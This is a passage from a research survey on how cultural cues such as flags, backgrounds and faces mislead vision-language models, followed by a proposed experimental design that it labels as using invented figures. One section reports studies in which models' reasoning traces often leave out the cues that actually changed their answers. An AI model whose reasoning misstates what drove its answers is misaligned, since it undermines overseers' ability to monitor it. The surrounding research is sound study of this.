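### Foreign streets and a control with teddy bears

*World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an unfamiliar object in a photograph could confuse a model even if the object had nothing to do with a culture. The researchers cut 247 dishes from 30 countries out of their original photographs and placed them on white backgrounds. They then used image-editing models to show each dish next to another dish, in front of a street or landmark, or with both. After several rounds of human checks, their collection, CultureMix, had about 23,000 images. They asked ten models to name each dish and the country it is "most closely associated with".

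Adding other dishes or backgrounds lowered the models' accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points in identifying countries and by 1 to 8 points in identifying names. Backgrounds lowered accuracy more than other dishes did. On average, 15% of the models' answers changed to the country of the added dish or background, and another 12% changed to a different country on the same continent.

As a control, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemini with an apple, a car, a pair of scissors and a teddy bear. Accuracy was generally similar or lower with the cultural items than with these neutral objects, and answers were less consistent. The researchers concluded that cultural information caused the changes. But the cases where accuracy was similar suggest that some of the loss comes from adding any object at all. The shifts towards the country associated with the added item are better evidence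 of a cultural effect, since a teddy bear should not make a model more likely to answer "Mexico".

Models did best when the dish and the background came from the same country, and worst when they came from different continents. This effect of distance is the opposite of the one in ConfusedTourist. A likely reason is that a street rarely identifies one country. A street in Vietnam looks somewhat like one in Thailand, so it still suggests the right part of the world for a Thai dish, while a Vietnamese flag suggests only Vietnam.

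Kim and colleagues also collected 100 real photographs of dishes served together, 50 with dishes from the same culture and 50 with dishes from different cultures. They marked the dish being tested with a red box. Models did better on that dish when it appeared beside one from the same culture than when it was cropped out on its own, and worse when it appeared beside one from another culture. Image editing alone therefore does not explain the effect. However, the two sets of photographs contain different dishes, so some of the gap may come from the dishes themselves.

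Some of the answer labels in CultureMix are doubtful. Karaage, a Japanese style of fried chicken, is listed under Kenya, and char siu, a Cantonese roast pork, is listed under Japan. A model that answers "Japan" for karaage would be marked wrong. These labels lower the accuracy figures, but they do not affect the finding that answers change when only the surroundings change.

The team tried three remedies on two small open models, Ovis2.5-9B and InternVL3-8B. They told the models to concentrate on the dish, asked them to reason step by step, or trained them further on about 5,000 images from CultureMix. The table shows the results for single dishes in front of a background, using only dishes that were not in the further training. Entropy measures how much a model's answers for the same dish vary between pictures, and is 0 if the model always gives the same answer.

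| | Ovis2.5: accuracy | Ovis2.5: entropy | InternVL3: accuracy | InternVL3: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 5.65% | 3.34 | 2.14% | 3.77 |
| Instruction to focus on the dish | 6.00% | 3.31 | 2.62% | 3.77 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.62% | 3.60 | 2.65% | 3.97 |
| Additional training | 8.59% | 2.52 | 4.16% | 2.76 |

Only the additional training produced statistically significant gains. It made both models noticeably more consistent, but more than 90% of their country answers were still wrong, so much of the improvement came from giving the same wrong answer more often. Training can make a model rely less on the background, but it cannot by itself teach the model about the dish.

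### Changing the person beside the dish

In *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) changed the apparent ethnicity of the person in the picture instead of the setting. Their collection, MixCuBe, has about 2,500 images of food, festivals and clothing from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used an image generator to replace the person in each original photograph with someone who looked African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian. They then asked GPT-4o and two other models which country the food, festival or clothing came from.

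Accuracy was 7.64% lower on average for the edited pictures. This may be partly because the edit damaged the food or clothing, or because the models had seen some of the original photographs in training. Accuracy fell by only 2.04% when the new person resembled most people in the country, such as an East Asian person in a Korean photograph. If editing alone had caused the drop, it should have been similar for every ethnicity. This comparison is the best check available, but it is imperfect because replacing a Korean person with another East Asian person changes fewer pixels, so the generator is less likely to damage something else.

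The effect varied greatly between countries. For the United Kingdom and the United States, nearly every loss was below 15%, but GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models, lost up to 58% on items from less well-represented cultures. Azerbaijani dishes such as plov and kebab have close relatives in Turkey and the Middle East, so the food alone doesn't identify the country and the face can sway the model's answer. Flags showed the same pattern in ConfusedTourist, where a neighbouring country's flag was the most misleading.

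The models also made more mistakes in naming the food itself. Accuracy on Korean and Azerbaijani dishes fell by up to 24% when the picture included a South Asian person. Faces do not look like food, so a surface feature is an unlikely explanation. The model may have inferred a country from the face and then chosen a dish from that country. Counting how many of the wrong names are South Asian dishes would test this. If most are not, damage from the editing would be the simpler explanation.

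### A country named "from the flag"

Some models produce written reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In one example from Irawan and colleagues, Gemini's trace described a wide-sleeved, embroidered garment as West or Central African and continued, "I'm leaning heavily towards the DRC (from the flag)", meaning the Democratic Republic of Congo. Gemini then tried to find the name for this type of clothing in the DRC.

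If the trace is accurate, the model made its inference through a culture, using the flag to identify a country and the country to narrow the search for a name. The accuracy figures are consistent with this: Gemini 2.5 Pro named 65.8% of the items correctly without a cue but only 47.4% with the flag of the nearest country. The model could instead have associated the flag directly with the name of a garment, but the two would have to have appeared together often in training. A direct association is much more plausible for the country answer, because flags and country names often appear together.

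Such a trace may not show why Gemini erred. Irawan and colleagues examined sample cases in which Gemini had answered wrongly, and the flag may feature just as prominently in the traces that led to correct answers. If so, mentioning it would not explain the error. The trace may also not be the model's full reasoning. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) report in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that Gemini's developer interface did not reveal its reasoning, so they prompted the model to write its reasoning into the answer.

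Balasubramanian and colleagues measured how often models mention, in their reasoning traces, a cue that changed their answer. They asked 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera, and added cues such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning (trial and error) mentioned the cues fairly often, though they mentioned visual cues less often than text. For all other models, the rate was close to zero. The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to mention a cue that seems reasonable to rely on. When the question is about a country, a flag is a more reasonable cue than a person's ethnicity, so traces might reveal the influence of flags but not of faces.

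Even an explanation that mentions one cue can omit another. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models for the colour of a shape and added a misleading mark to the image, a misleading text hint, or both. With both cues, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the suggested wrong answer in 49 of 50 cases. Its explanation mentioned only the text in 35 of these cases, only the mark in three, both in five and neither in six. Someone reading the 35 explanations would conclude that the text was responsible, although the mark alone had produced the same kind of error in 44 of the 50 cases. In 40 of those 44, the explanation did not mention the mark.

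The same team tested whether the content of an explanation matters. They took 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues, on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave three correct answers after its own explanation. When they replaced that explanation with one the model had written without the cues, it got 30 right. When they supplied only the answer from the cue-free run, it got 38 right. When they supplied the cue-free explanation with its answer removed, it got one right, but the edited text contained little beyond general strategies. A country named early in a trace could similarly influence everything that follows, whatever the reasons given for it.

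The altered pictures are better evidence than the trace that the flag affects the answer, because only the flag changed. The trace suggests that the model may first identify a country from the flag and then name a garment from that country. One could test this by replacing "DRC" with "Ghana" in the trace and checking whether the model then names a Ghanaian garment.

### More reasoning and newer models

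Irawan and colleagues found no significant benefit from reasoning modes, but the detailed results for GPT-5 are less clear. When a neighbouring country's flag was pasted into the picture, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points at the high reasoning setting and by 28 at the minimal one. Each result comes from roughly 211 pictures, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. More reasoning seems to have reduced the effect of flags on GPT-5, but far from eliminated it.

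Other tests of step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results. In *World in a Frame*, reasoning sometimes made a model rely more on the background. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added meaningful but irrelevant things to pictures and found that reasoning models were consistently less robust than the models they were built from. In *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026), however, reasoning improved the six models' answers to ordinary questions about Bengali culture. These results make sense if reasoning helps a model connect a picture with what it learned in training. That helps when the clues in the picture agree, but it also gives a misleading clue more chances to affect the answer.

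No one seems to have repeated the flag experiment on models released later in 2026, so the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 may be out of date. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested some newer models with misleading marks and hints, on questions that the models had answered correctly without them. On questions about art style and visual similarity, gpt-6-luna switched to the suggested wrong answer in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned either cue. Claude Haiku 5.5 switched in 19 of 21 cases and mentioned a cue in 15 of them. On recoloured photographs, gpt-6-luna switched in none of 48 cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 49. These samples are small and unrelated to culture, but they suggest that newer models can still be misled, perhaps mainly when the answer isn't clear from the picture.

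### Fires that models label as festivals

Sometimes the misleading cue is in the question. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed nine models 77 pictures of fire: 30 of Western festivals, 37 of non-Western traditions and ten of emergencies such as wildfires. For every picture, including the emergencies, they asked the models to identify "the cultural event or tradition shown in this image".

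GPT-4o and two Claude models recognised all ten emergencies. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, an open model, recognised seven and labelled one wildfire as Guy Fawkes Night, a British bonfire festival. Yu and colleagues call these errors symbolic shortcuts, because the model directly links fire to its most familiar association. They warn that such errors could be dangerous in safety systems.

The prompt makes this evidence weaker because it presents the picture as a cultural event. Yu and colleagues chose it as a worst case and suggest "What is shown in this image?" as a neutral alternative. Without results from the neutral prompt, we cannot tell how many errors came from the fire and how many from the question. The festivals the models named are more informative, since the prompt does not mention Britain. Several models defaulted to Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man, an American desert festival.

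Yu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bias towards the West. The models recognised Burning Man in 60% to 100% of the pictures and scored 0% on Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in China, although one of the paper's examples shows GPT-4o naming Huobajie correctly. But no model exceeded 10% on Samhuinn, a Scottish fire festival, while GPT-4o reached 43% on Peru's Inti Raymi. How often a festival appears online may explain these results better than whether it is Western, although some of the percentages are based on only a handful of pictures.

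### Is a flag legitimate evidence?

A flag next to a dish often indicates where the dish comes from. Restaurants, cookbooks and food stalls use flags this way, and a small flag in the corner of a picture looks like a label. One could therefore object that ConfusedTourist penalizes models for a sensible inference. *World in a Frame* found that surroundings from the right country made models more accurate, which supports the objection. A model that ignored surroundings would do worse on many ordinary photographs.

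Comparing near and distant countries helps to assess this. For example, the look of a dish might make its true country four times as probable as a neighbouring country and 1,000 times as probable as a distant one, while a flag multiplies the odds of its own country by 20. The neighbour's flag would then make the neighbour five times as probable as the true country, but with the distant country's flag, the true country would still be 50 times as probable as the distant one. A model that weighs the evidence this way will make mistakes with neighbours' flags but few with those of distant countries.

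GPT-5 with high reasoning roughly fits this description. It named the flag's country in 12% of cases when the country was distant and in 38% when it was near. The objection reasonably defends this model, though it does not show that the model gave the flag the right weight. Qwen3-VL-8B named the flag's country in 84% of cases when the country was distant and 87% when it was near. This is hard to defend, because the model had correctly identified the origin of 45% of the items without a flag, and most of these answers became wrong when a small flag was added in the corner.

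What counts as evidence also depends on the question. To identify where a photograph was taken, a model should use the street and may have to discount a misleading sign. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tests this with a prompt to name the country "based on the visual scene only", meaning features such as architecture, vegetation and road layout. The scene is the correct evidence in this test, whereas in ConfusedTourist it is a distraction.

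The phrase "originally comes" in ConfusedTourist makes the setting less relevant, and at least one trace reflects this. Gemini's reasoning mentioned the Turkish surroundings of a robe but treated the question as being about the robe's origin, "not where it's displayed". *World in a Frame* uses the looser wording "most closely associated with". A dish can be closely associated with a country where it did not originate, so a street in that country is more relevant to the answer.

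Unclear questions seem to be only part of the reason models rely on the flag, at least for the open models tested, because clearer wording did not solve the problem. Irawan and colleagues added an instruction to identify the item "based on the object itself, not from surrounding cues". It helped in several cases, but for one garment, where only the country had been wrong, the model now got the name wrong as well. They give examples but no success rate. In *World in a Frame*, a similar instruction raised accuracy with backgrounds by less than half a percentage point.

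Comparing the models with people would be a better standard. If people who know the dishes also named the neighbour's country a third of the time, GPT-5's errors would look like ordinary uncertainty. Yu and colleagues considered such a comparison beyond the scope of their study, and in their main results, the other three experiments compare each model only with its own answers to other pictures.

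The objection is weaker for the faces in *When Tom Eats Kimchi*. A person's ethnicity is some evidence of what they are eating, but much weaker evidence than a flag someone has put next to the plate, because people of every ethnicity eat foreign food. A model that is less likely to recognise kimchi when a South Asian person is eating it has the same fault as one that guesses someone's home state from their face.

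The objection also concerns only whether the model is at fault. A model that infers a country from a flag, and then a dish from the country, is using culture to reach its answer, whether or not the flag is good evidence.

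## How to design a test that separates the explanations

Most experiments on cultural cues add or change one thing in a picture and compare the model's output before and after. Carter and colleagues did this with noodles, and *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* did it with flags. Such a comparison can show that a cue affects the label, but it seldom shows why. Adding noodles to an empty corner of a frying pan changes both how the picture looks and its link with China, and few of the experiments varied one without the other.

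A full test on the wok and the frying pan would vary cultural and surface cues separately, then look inside the network, and also change the training data. No one seems to have run such a test, so all the results for woks and frying pans in this section are invented.

### Counting cues in the training photographs

ImageNet has at most 1,300 training photographs per label, so one person could go through all the woks and frying pans in a few days and note which cues each photograph shows. Suppose there are 1,300 photographs of each, with these counts:

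| Cue | Woks | Frying pans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese noodles | 260 | 26 | 10 |
| Spaghetti | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| Chinese dumplings | 26 | 13 | 2 |
| Ravioli | 13 | 13 | 1 |

If the cue is independent of everything else in the photograph, a well-calibrated network would add the natural logarithm of the ratio to the logit of "wok" relative to "frying pan". This is 2.3 for noodles, 0.7 for dumplings, and 0 for spaghetti and ravioli. If spaghetti still raises the relative logit of "wok", the network is probably failing to distinguish spaghetti from noodles.

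When a model was trained on hundreds of millions of web images, researchers have to count cues in a sample. If none of 3,000 wok pictures chosen at random from the training set shows a cue, the cue probably appears in fewer than 0.1% of the set's wok pictures. The counts show which associations the network could have learned, but not which ones it uses.

### Varying look and culture separately

The researcher takes 200 new photographs of frying pans that the classifier labels correctly and pastes four kinds of food into each of them, one at a time:

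| | Chinese | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Strands | Noodles | Spaghetti |
| Filled parcels | Dumplings | Ravioli |

All the patches are the same size, in the same position and of similar brightness. None includes a bowl, chopsticks or lettering. Each food needs several cut-outs, perhaps ten, because a single picture of ravioli might contain a basil leaf that affects the result.

The test also needs several control patches. A plain grey patch shows the effect of covering part of the pan, and random noise shows the effect of adding any busy texture. A piece of the same photograph, cut out and pasted back, shows whether the edges of a patch matter. A fried egg tests for an effect of food in general, and yarn tests for an effect of strands that are not food.

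The best outcome to measure is the difference between the two logits:

D = z_wok − z_frying pan

The effect of a patch on a photograph is D with that patch minus D with the grey patch. Because of the softmax, the odds of "wok" against "frying pan" are exp(D), so an effect of 0.7 roughly doubles them. Measuring D also detects effects that are too small to change the label.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

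| Explanation | Noodles | Spaghetti | Dumplings | Ravioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface feature | Rise | Rise | None | None |
| Direct association with noodles | Rise | None | None | None |
| Inference through a culture | Rise | None | Rise | None |

Three numbers summarise the results:

look = [(noodles + spaghetti) − (dumplings + ravioli)] / 2

culture = [(noodles + dumplings) − (spaghetti + ravioli)] / 2

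interaction = (noodles − spaghetti) − (dumplings − ravioli)

The interaction is easy to overlook, but it can show that the network responds only to the combination of look and culture, as a direct association predicts. If only Chinese noodles have an effect, and that effect is 1, the interaction is 1. Look and culture each come out at 0.5, so without the interaction, the network might seem to use both separately.

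Suppose the average effects are 1.20 for noodles, 0.90 for spaghetti, 0.35 for dumplings and 0.05 for ravioli. The effect of look is then 0.85, the effect of culture is 0.30 and the interaction is 0. Strands multiply the odds of "wok" by about 2.3, and Chinese food multiplies them by about 1.35. The surface feature would explain most of the error, but something connected with China would also contribute.

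That contribution may not come from inferring a culture. In the invented counts, dumplings are twice as common with woks as with frying pans, so the network could have learned a direct link from dumplings to "wok". The similarity between dumplings and ravioli makes the comparison fair, but a classifier that cannot tell them apart would show no effect of culture even if it represented China. A second pair that is hard to confuse, such as a red paper lantern and an Italian stovetop coffee pot, would help, although these objects differ in many ways besides culture.

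### Statistics for paired images

Every photograph appears with every patch, so the researcher can calculate look, culture and interaction for each photograph and then average them. *Causal-HalBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses edited images to study models that report objects which are not there, calls such an average the average causal effect. With n photographs and a standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

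average ± 1.96 × s / √n

If the standard deviation for culture is 1.0, the interval for 200 photographs is 0.30 ± 0.14, or 0.16 to 0.44. The interaction adds and subtracts four effects without halving the result, so its standard deviation would be about twice as large, giving an interval of 0 ± 0.28. A test large enough to detect an effect of culture may therefore be too small to rule out a direct association.

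Pairing greatly reduces the margin of error. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 3 across frying pans. If the researcher used 200 photographs for Chinese food and 200 others for Italian food, the margin of error would be about 0.59 instead of 0.14, too large to distinguish an effect of 0.30 from chance.

The labels need a different test, McNemar's, which compares the number of photographs that change only with one food to the number that change only with the other. Suppose 70 of the 200 photographs become "wok" with noodles and 58 do with spaghetti. If 50 change with both, then 20 change only with noodles and 8 only with spaghetti. In 28 coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 3.6% of the time.

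Putting ten noodle cut-outs in 200 photographs produces 2,000 images, but they are not independent observations because they share photographs and cut-outs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, with 480 images made from 48 photographs. They used a clustered bootstrap, which draws source photographs at random with replacement, keeps all the versions of each one, and recalculates the result. The spread of results over many repetitions gives the confidence interval. In the wok test, the researcher should also resample the cut-outs, since the conclusion is about noodles in general, not these ten pictures.

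Someone who tests 20 cues that have no effect should expect one of them to be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / m

and accepts the results up to that rank. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.036 and 0.60, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four pass. The stricter Bonferroni correction would compare them all with 0.01 and accept only the first. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of how image generators depict six countries, used Benjamini–Hochberg to test which countries the generators showed as more modern or more traditional.

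### Cues that never appeared with a wok

A network cannot have learned a direct association between "wok" and an object that never appeared in a training photograph of a wok. Researchers can use the counts to find such objects. If no training photograph of a wok shows an erhu (a two-stringed Chinese fiddle) or a dragon boat, they can add these to pictures of frying pans. Each object needs a comparison object of similar shape and colour from another culture, such as a violin for the erhu and a gondola for the dragon boat. Lettering is best avoided because Chinese characters affected predictions of "carton" through their strokes.

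With 20 such pairs, the simplest analysis is to count how often the Chinese object raises the score for "wok" more than its partner does. If neither kind of object had a systematic advantage, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1.2% of the time. Such a split in favour of the Chinese objects would be hard to explain with surface features, unless those objects share a colour or material.

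The network may still have linked dragon boats to woks indirectly, by seeing dragon boats near red lanterns under another label and red lanterns near woks. But if it has combined dragon boats, lanterns and erhus into one internal feature that raises the score for "wok", that feature does much of what a representation of Chinese culture would do, and the disagreement would be mostly about what to call it.

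Finding no effect is less informative, because an ImageNet classifier may never have learned what an erhu is, or may have learned to recognise it without associating it with anything else from China.

### Changing the setting with generated images

A kitchen or a street will not fit into the corner of a photograph, so testing the effect of a setting usually requires an image generator. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, developed an early automatic method for this:

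1. A captioning model describes a photograph.
2. A language model changes one part of the caption, such as an object, an adjective or the background. A filter removes changes that are too close in meaning to the label.
3. An image generator first finds settings that reproduce the original photograph, and then generates a new version from the changed caption while keeping most of the layout.
4. A program checks that the image changed in the same way as the caption.

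The last check uses CLIP's image-text space. If x and c are the original image and caption, x′ and c′ are the new ones, and E gives CLIP's list of numbers for each, the program calculates the cosine similarity

[E(x′) − E(x)] · [E(c′) − E(c)] / (‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ‖E(c′) − E(c)‖)

A low value means that the edit did something other than what the caption described.

Prabhu and colleagues used photographs from 15 ImageNet labels for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. As a control, they passed the photographs through the generator without changing the captions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

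| Model | Original | Reconstructed | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 48.3 |

Some of the edits revealed specific shortcuts. ResNet-50 recognised dog sleds less well when the huskies were replaced with another breed. According to Georgia Tech's *Stress Test Method Detects When Object Recognition Models are Using Shortcuts* (2023), models also recognised seat belts less well when the caption placed the belts in a bus instead of a car.

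The reconstructed images show that redrawing a picture with the generator does not by itself lower accuracy. They are a weaker control for the effects of editing, because the edited images differed much more from real photographs on a standard measure (55.4, compared with 13.6 for the reconstructions). Some edits also removed the labelled object. In a sample of 50 edited images, 15 people judged the original label still plausible 95% of the time. If 5% of all the edited images have wrong labels, and ResNet-50 would otherwise have recognised about 80% of those, wrong labels could account for up to 4 points of its 5.8-point loss in accuracy.

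### How unintended changes get into the images

Image generators have also learned cultural associations, which can contaminate the test. When Prabhu and colleagues' method changed "people" to "athletes", the generator also changed the people's apparent race. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" made the person more muscular and changed their apparent gender. A generator asked to make a kitchen look Chinese might well add a wok, and the label "wok" would then be correct.

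The cultural content may also be poor. In *Exposing Blindspots*, image-editing models often changed the colours or added generic props instead of making a scene fit the country and period. After five rounds of editing, people from the countries concerned rated the images much lower, but an automatic score based on CLIP stayed level or rose slightly. A caricature of a Chinese kitchen could therefore pass a check that uses only CLIP. If CLIP is also the model under test, it may make the same mistakes in both the check and the test.

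Discarding bad images helps, but it can make the remaining set less representative. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports difficulty generating clear pictures of unusual things, such as animals with the wrong number of legs. The rejection rates are consistent with generators producing familiar arrangements more readily, though some images were rejected for ambiguity or poor quality. Similarly, a generator could keep drawing a wok instead of a frying pan in a Chinese kitchen, so the pictures left after filtering might be those in which the kitchen looks least Chinese.

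Chen and colleagues used one of the more thorough sets of checks. They had an image editor change only the apparent race and gender of the person's face in real photographs, and then examined the results in several ways:

- The average change was 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it.
- GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the images it checked.
- In 12.1% of the images, the person's expression differed from the most common one among versions of the same photograph. Leaving these out hardly changed the pattern of results for perceived safety.

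The first check is only partly reassuring, because if the figures are averages per pixel and the face fills a tenth of the picture, the changes outside the face add up to more than those inside it. The changes outside may be harmless, such as slight differences in sharpness, but a person should look at a sample to make sure.

Editing the images seems to have been worthwhile. Gemini's salary estimates for Black people differed from its overall estimates about five times as much in VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs, as in the edited images. For education, the difference in VisBias was only half as large as in the edited images. The two sets differ in more than background control, but the comparison suggests that uncontrolled photographs can understate an effect as well as exaggerate one.

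For Cultural Counterfactuals, which shows the same person in different settings, Thoughtworks describes an automatic filter that kept an image only if its CLIP similarity was at least 0.85 to the original picture of the person and at least 0.75 to the original setting. A program then removed the person, and a version of Qwen2.5-VL had to identify the setting from what was left. Removing the person is a good precaution, because the model might otherwise guess the setting from their appearance. But the filter favours settings that Qwen recognises easily, which are probably the most stereotypical ones. The models tested also included a smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL, whose ability to recognise the settings may therefore look better than it is.

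An edit to one part of an image can legitimately change other parts. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), a vision-language model draws a graph of how the concepts in an image affect each other, and an image generator makes edits that follow the graph. To use such a graph in the kitchen example, the researcher would have to decide in advance whether different utensils are part of the change or a confounder. The model that draws the graph may add stereotypes, so a person should review the graph. *V-SEAM* (2025) keeps edits narrower by changing one attribute, object or relation at a time.

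Large benchmarks do not replace these checks. *VLM Reality Check* has 95,317 questions about original and edited images, including 9,281 on what it calls cultural visual bias. Its supplement reports that changing the background lowered accuracy on the cultural questions by an average of 21.3 points, compared with 7.4 for changing colours. For questions about spurious correlations, it reports an average loss of 32.4 points from background changes, but a different table for what seems to be the same comparison lists no model with a loss above 22.7. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the figures are not reliable enough to show how much backgrounds matter.

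The best comparison for the wok test would use one generator to place the same frying pan in a Chinese kitchen and in an Italian one. Any damage from editing should then affect both images about equally. Each edit needs several versions, and a person who does not know the classifier's outputs should remove any that contain a wok or an altered pan.

### Changing the representation of a country

Finding that Chinese dumplings or a Chinese kitchen changes the classifier's output still does not show how the change arises inside the network. Causal mediation analysis addresses this by dividing an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. For example, a drug might act on a disease directly, and also indirectly if it causes headaches that lead patients to take aspirin.

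Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to gender in language models. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13. The team then left "nurse" in the sentence but gave some of the network's components the activations they would have had with "man". If the ratio rises, those components carry part of the effect. In a related test on a small GPT-2 model, changing 10 of its 144 attention heads (components that pass information between words) had as much effect as changing all of them. An untrained copy of the model showed almost no effect of gender, so the bias must come from training.

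For the wok, the researcher would compare dumplings (x = 1) with ravioli (x = 0), which look similar. The mediator m is the amount of the network's activations that lies along a concept direction v for China. To set it to a chosen value, the researcher replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + (m − h · v) v

where v has length 1. Let m₁ be the value that the dumplings produce and m₀ the value that the ravioli produce. If D(x, m) is the logit difference for picture x with the mediator set to m, the effects are

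total effect = D(1, m₁) − D(0, m₀)

direct effect = D(1, m₀) − D(0, m₀)

indirect effect = D(0, m₁) − D(0, m₀)

The direct effect comes from showing dumplings while holding the representation of China at its ravioli level. The indirect effect comes from showing ravioli while raising the representation to its dumpling level. Here is an invented example:

| Picture | Mediator at ravioli level | Mediator at dumpling level |
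|---|---|---|
| Ravioli | −1.50 | −1.30 |
| Dumplings | −1.44 | −1.20 |

The total effect is 0.30, the direct effect is 0.06 and the indirect effect is 0.20. The remaining 0.04 appears only when both the picture and the mediator change. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024) defines the direct effect as D(1, m₁) − D(0, m₁), which is 0.10 here, so the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. About two-thirds of the total effect would pass through the representation of China. That would be strong evidence for inference through a culture, provided that v represents China.

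This condition is hard to meet. If the pictures used to find v include woks, changing v will change the "wok" logit simply because v partly represents woks. The researcher should therefore build the direction from pictures without kitchens or food, and check that changing it barely affects how well the network recognises woks in plain surroundings. Changing random directions or directions for other countries should also have much less effect than changing v. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), switching off neurons that responded to one of 25 cultures mainly harmed answers about that culture, while switching off random neurons changed little. This suggests that some models have usable mediators, although the test used cultural questions, not ordinary labels such as "wok".

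A sparse autoencoder can also help find a mediator. It is a second network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selected features that were more active, on average, in pictures with a spurious cue than in pictures without it, then set those features to zero and measured the change in accuracy. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared such features in CLIP with features from random, untrained autoencoders and did not always find a clear difference. A feature that seems to represent China should therefore do better than random features in the same test.

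Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied mediation analysis to GLIP, a model that locates objects in images. For each object, they compared how often the model wrongly reported it in pictures of men and in pictures of women. The absolute differences added up to 1.434 on the COCO photographs. Some of this is chance, since dividing pictures of the same gender at random gave 0.278 for men and 0.359 for women. Masking the people reduced the total to 0.967. Changing only the part of the network that processes images achieved about 53% of that reduction.

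Masking removes everything about a person, including pose and clothes, so the reduction is not purely an effect of gender. The remaining 0.967 is also well above chance. Much of that difference probably comes from the surroundings, which would fit Meister and colleagues' finding that backgrounds alone often reveal a person's gender.

### Retraining on different photographs

If the training photographs caused the association, changing them should change it. Replacing 234 ordinary photographs of frying pans with ones that contain Chinese noodles would bring the number of noodle photographs under each label to 260. A large drop in the noodle effect would not confirm that the imbalance was responsible, however, because all three explanations predict a drop. The network could learn to rely less on noodles whatever caused the association.

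It is more informative to add one cue and measure the effect of another. The table shows what should happen to the effect of Chinese noodles on "wok":

| Photographs added to "frying pan" | Surface feature | Direct association | Inference through a culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pans with spaghetti | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Pans beside Chinese objects without strands | Little change | Little change | Falls |

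If the network uses the same feature for noodles and spaghetti, training it on pictures of spaghetti in frying pans will make that feature less useful as evidence for a wok. If it uses a representation of China, training it on pictures of Chinese teapots and lanterns beside frying pans will make that representation less useful as evidence for a wok. The network could also learn the new pictures as exceptions and keep the old link, so finding no change is weaker evidence than finding that the link has weakened.

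Two networks trained on the same photographs can differ because training starts from random weights, so the researcher should train several networks on each version of the data and treat each network as one observation. Another set of networks should be trained with the same number of extra ordinary pictures of frying pans, to show the effect of having more frying-pan pictures. Other cues are also worth testing after retraining, because suppressing one cue can strengthen another, as Li and colleagues found with city and country cars.

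A university group can train a ResNet-50 several times but cannot train a large vision-language model. Adjusting only the final layer takes much less compute. It can change how strongly existing features count towards "wok", but it cannot make the network separate noodles from spaghetti if earlier layers represent them the same way.

### Testing a model through its interface

Outsiders can often submit images to a company's model but can't access its activations or training data, so they can't use mediation analysis or retrain the model. They can still run the crossed test and the test with unfamiliar cues, though they can't be sure that a cue never appeared with a wok in training.

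If the interface returns only a label, the researcher can submit the same image many times with random sampling turned on and count how often the model gives each label. Suppose a model answers "wok" in 30 of 100 attempts with noodles and in 12 of 100 with spaghetti. The difference in log-odds is ln(30/70) − ln(12/88), or about 1.1, which can be used in place of a difference in logits.

If an interface always gives the same answer for the same image, the researcher can generate a series of pans that gradually become rounder and deeper, and find the point at which the label changes to "wok". If adding Chinese noodles makes the label change four images earlier and adding spaghetti makes it change three images earlier, most of the effect does not depend on the noodles being Chinese.

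Chen and colleagues gave models three kinds of task that can be run through an interface alone: choosing an answer about one picture from a list, recommending a salary, and a forced choice between two versions of a photograph. Because the order of the two versions could affect the forced choice, they asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and kept the pair only if the model chose the same picture both times. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, and 87.3% of those discarded were refusals. Refusals were most common for questions about who seemed safe to approach, and refusal rates also varied more by race on those questions, so the remaining answers may not be representative.

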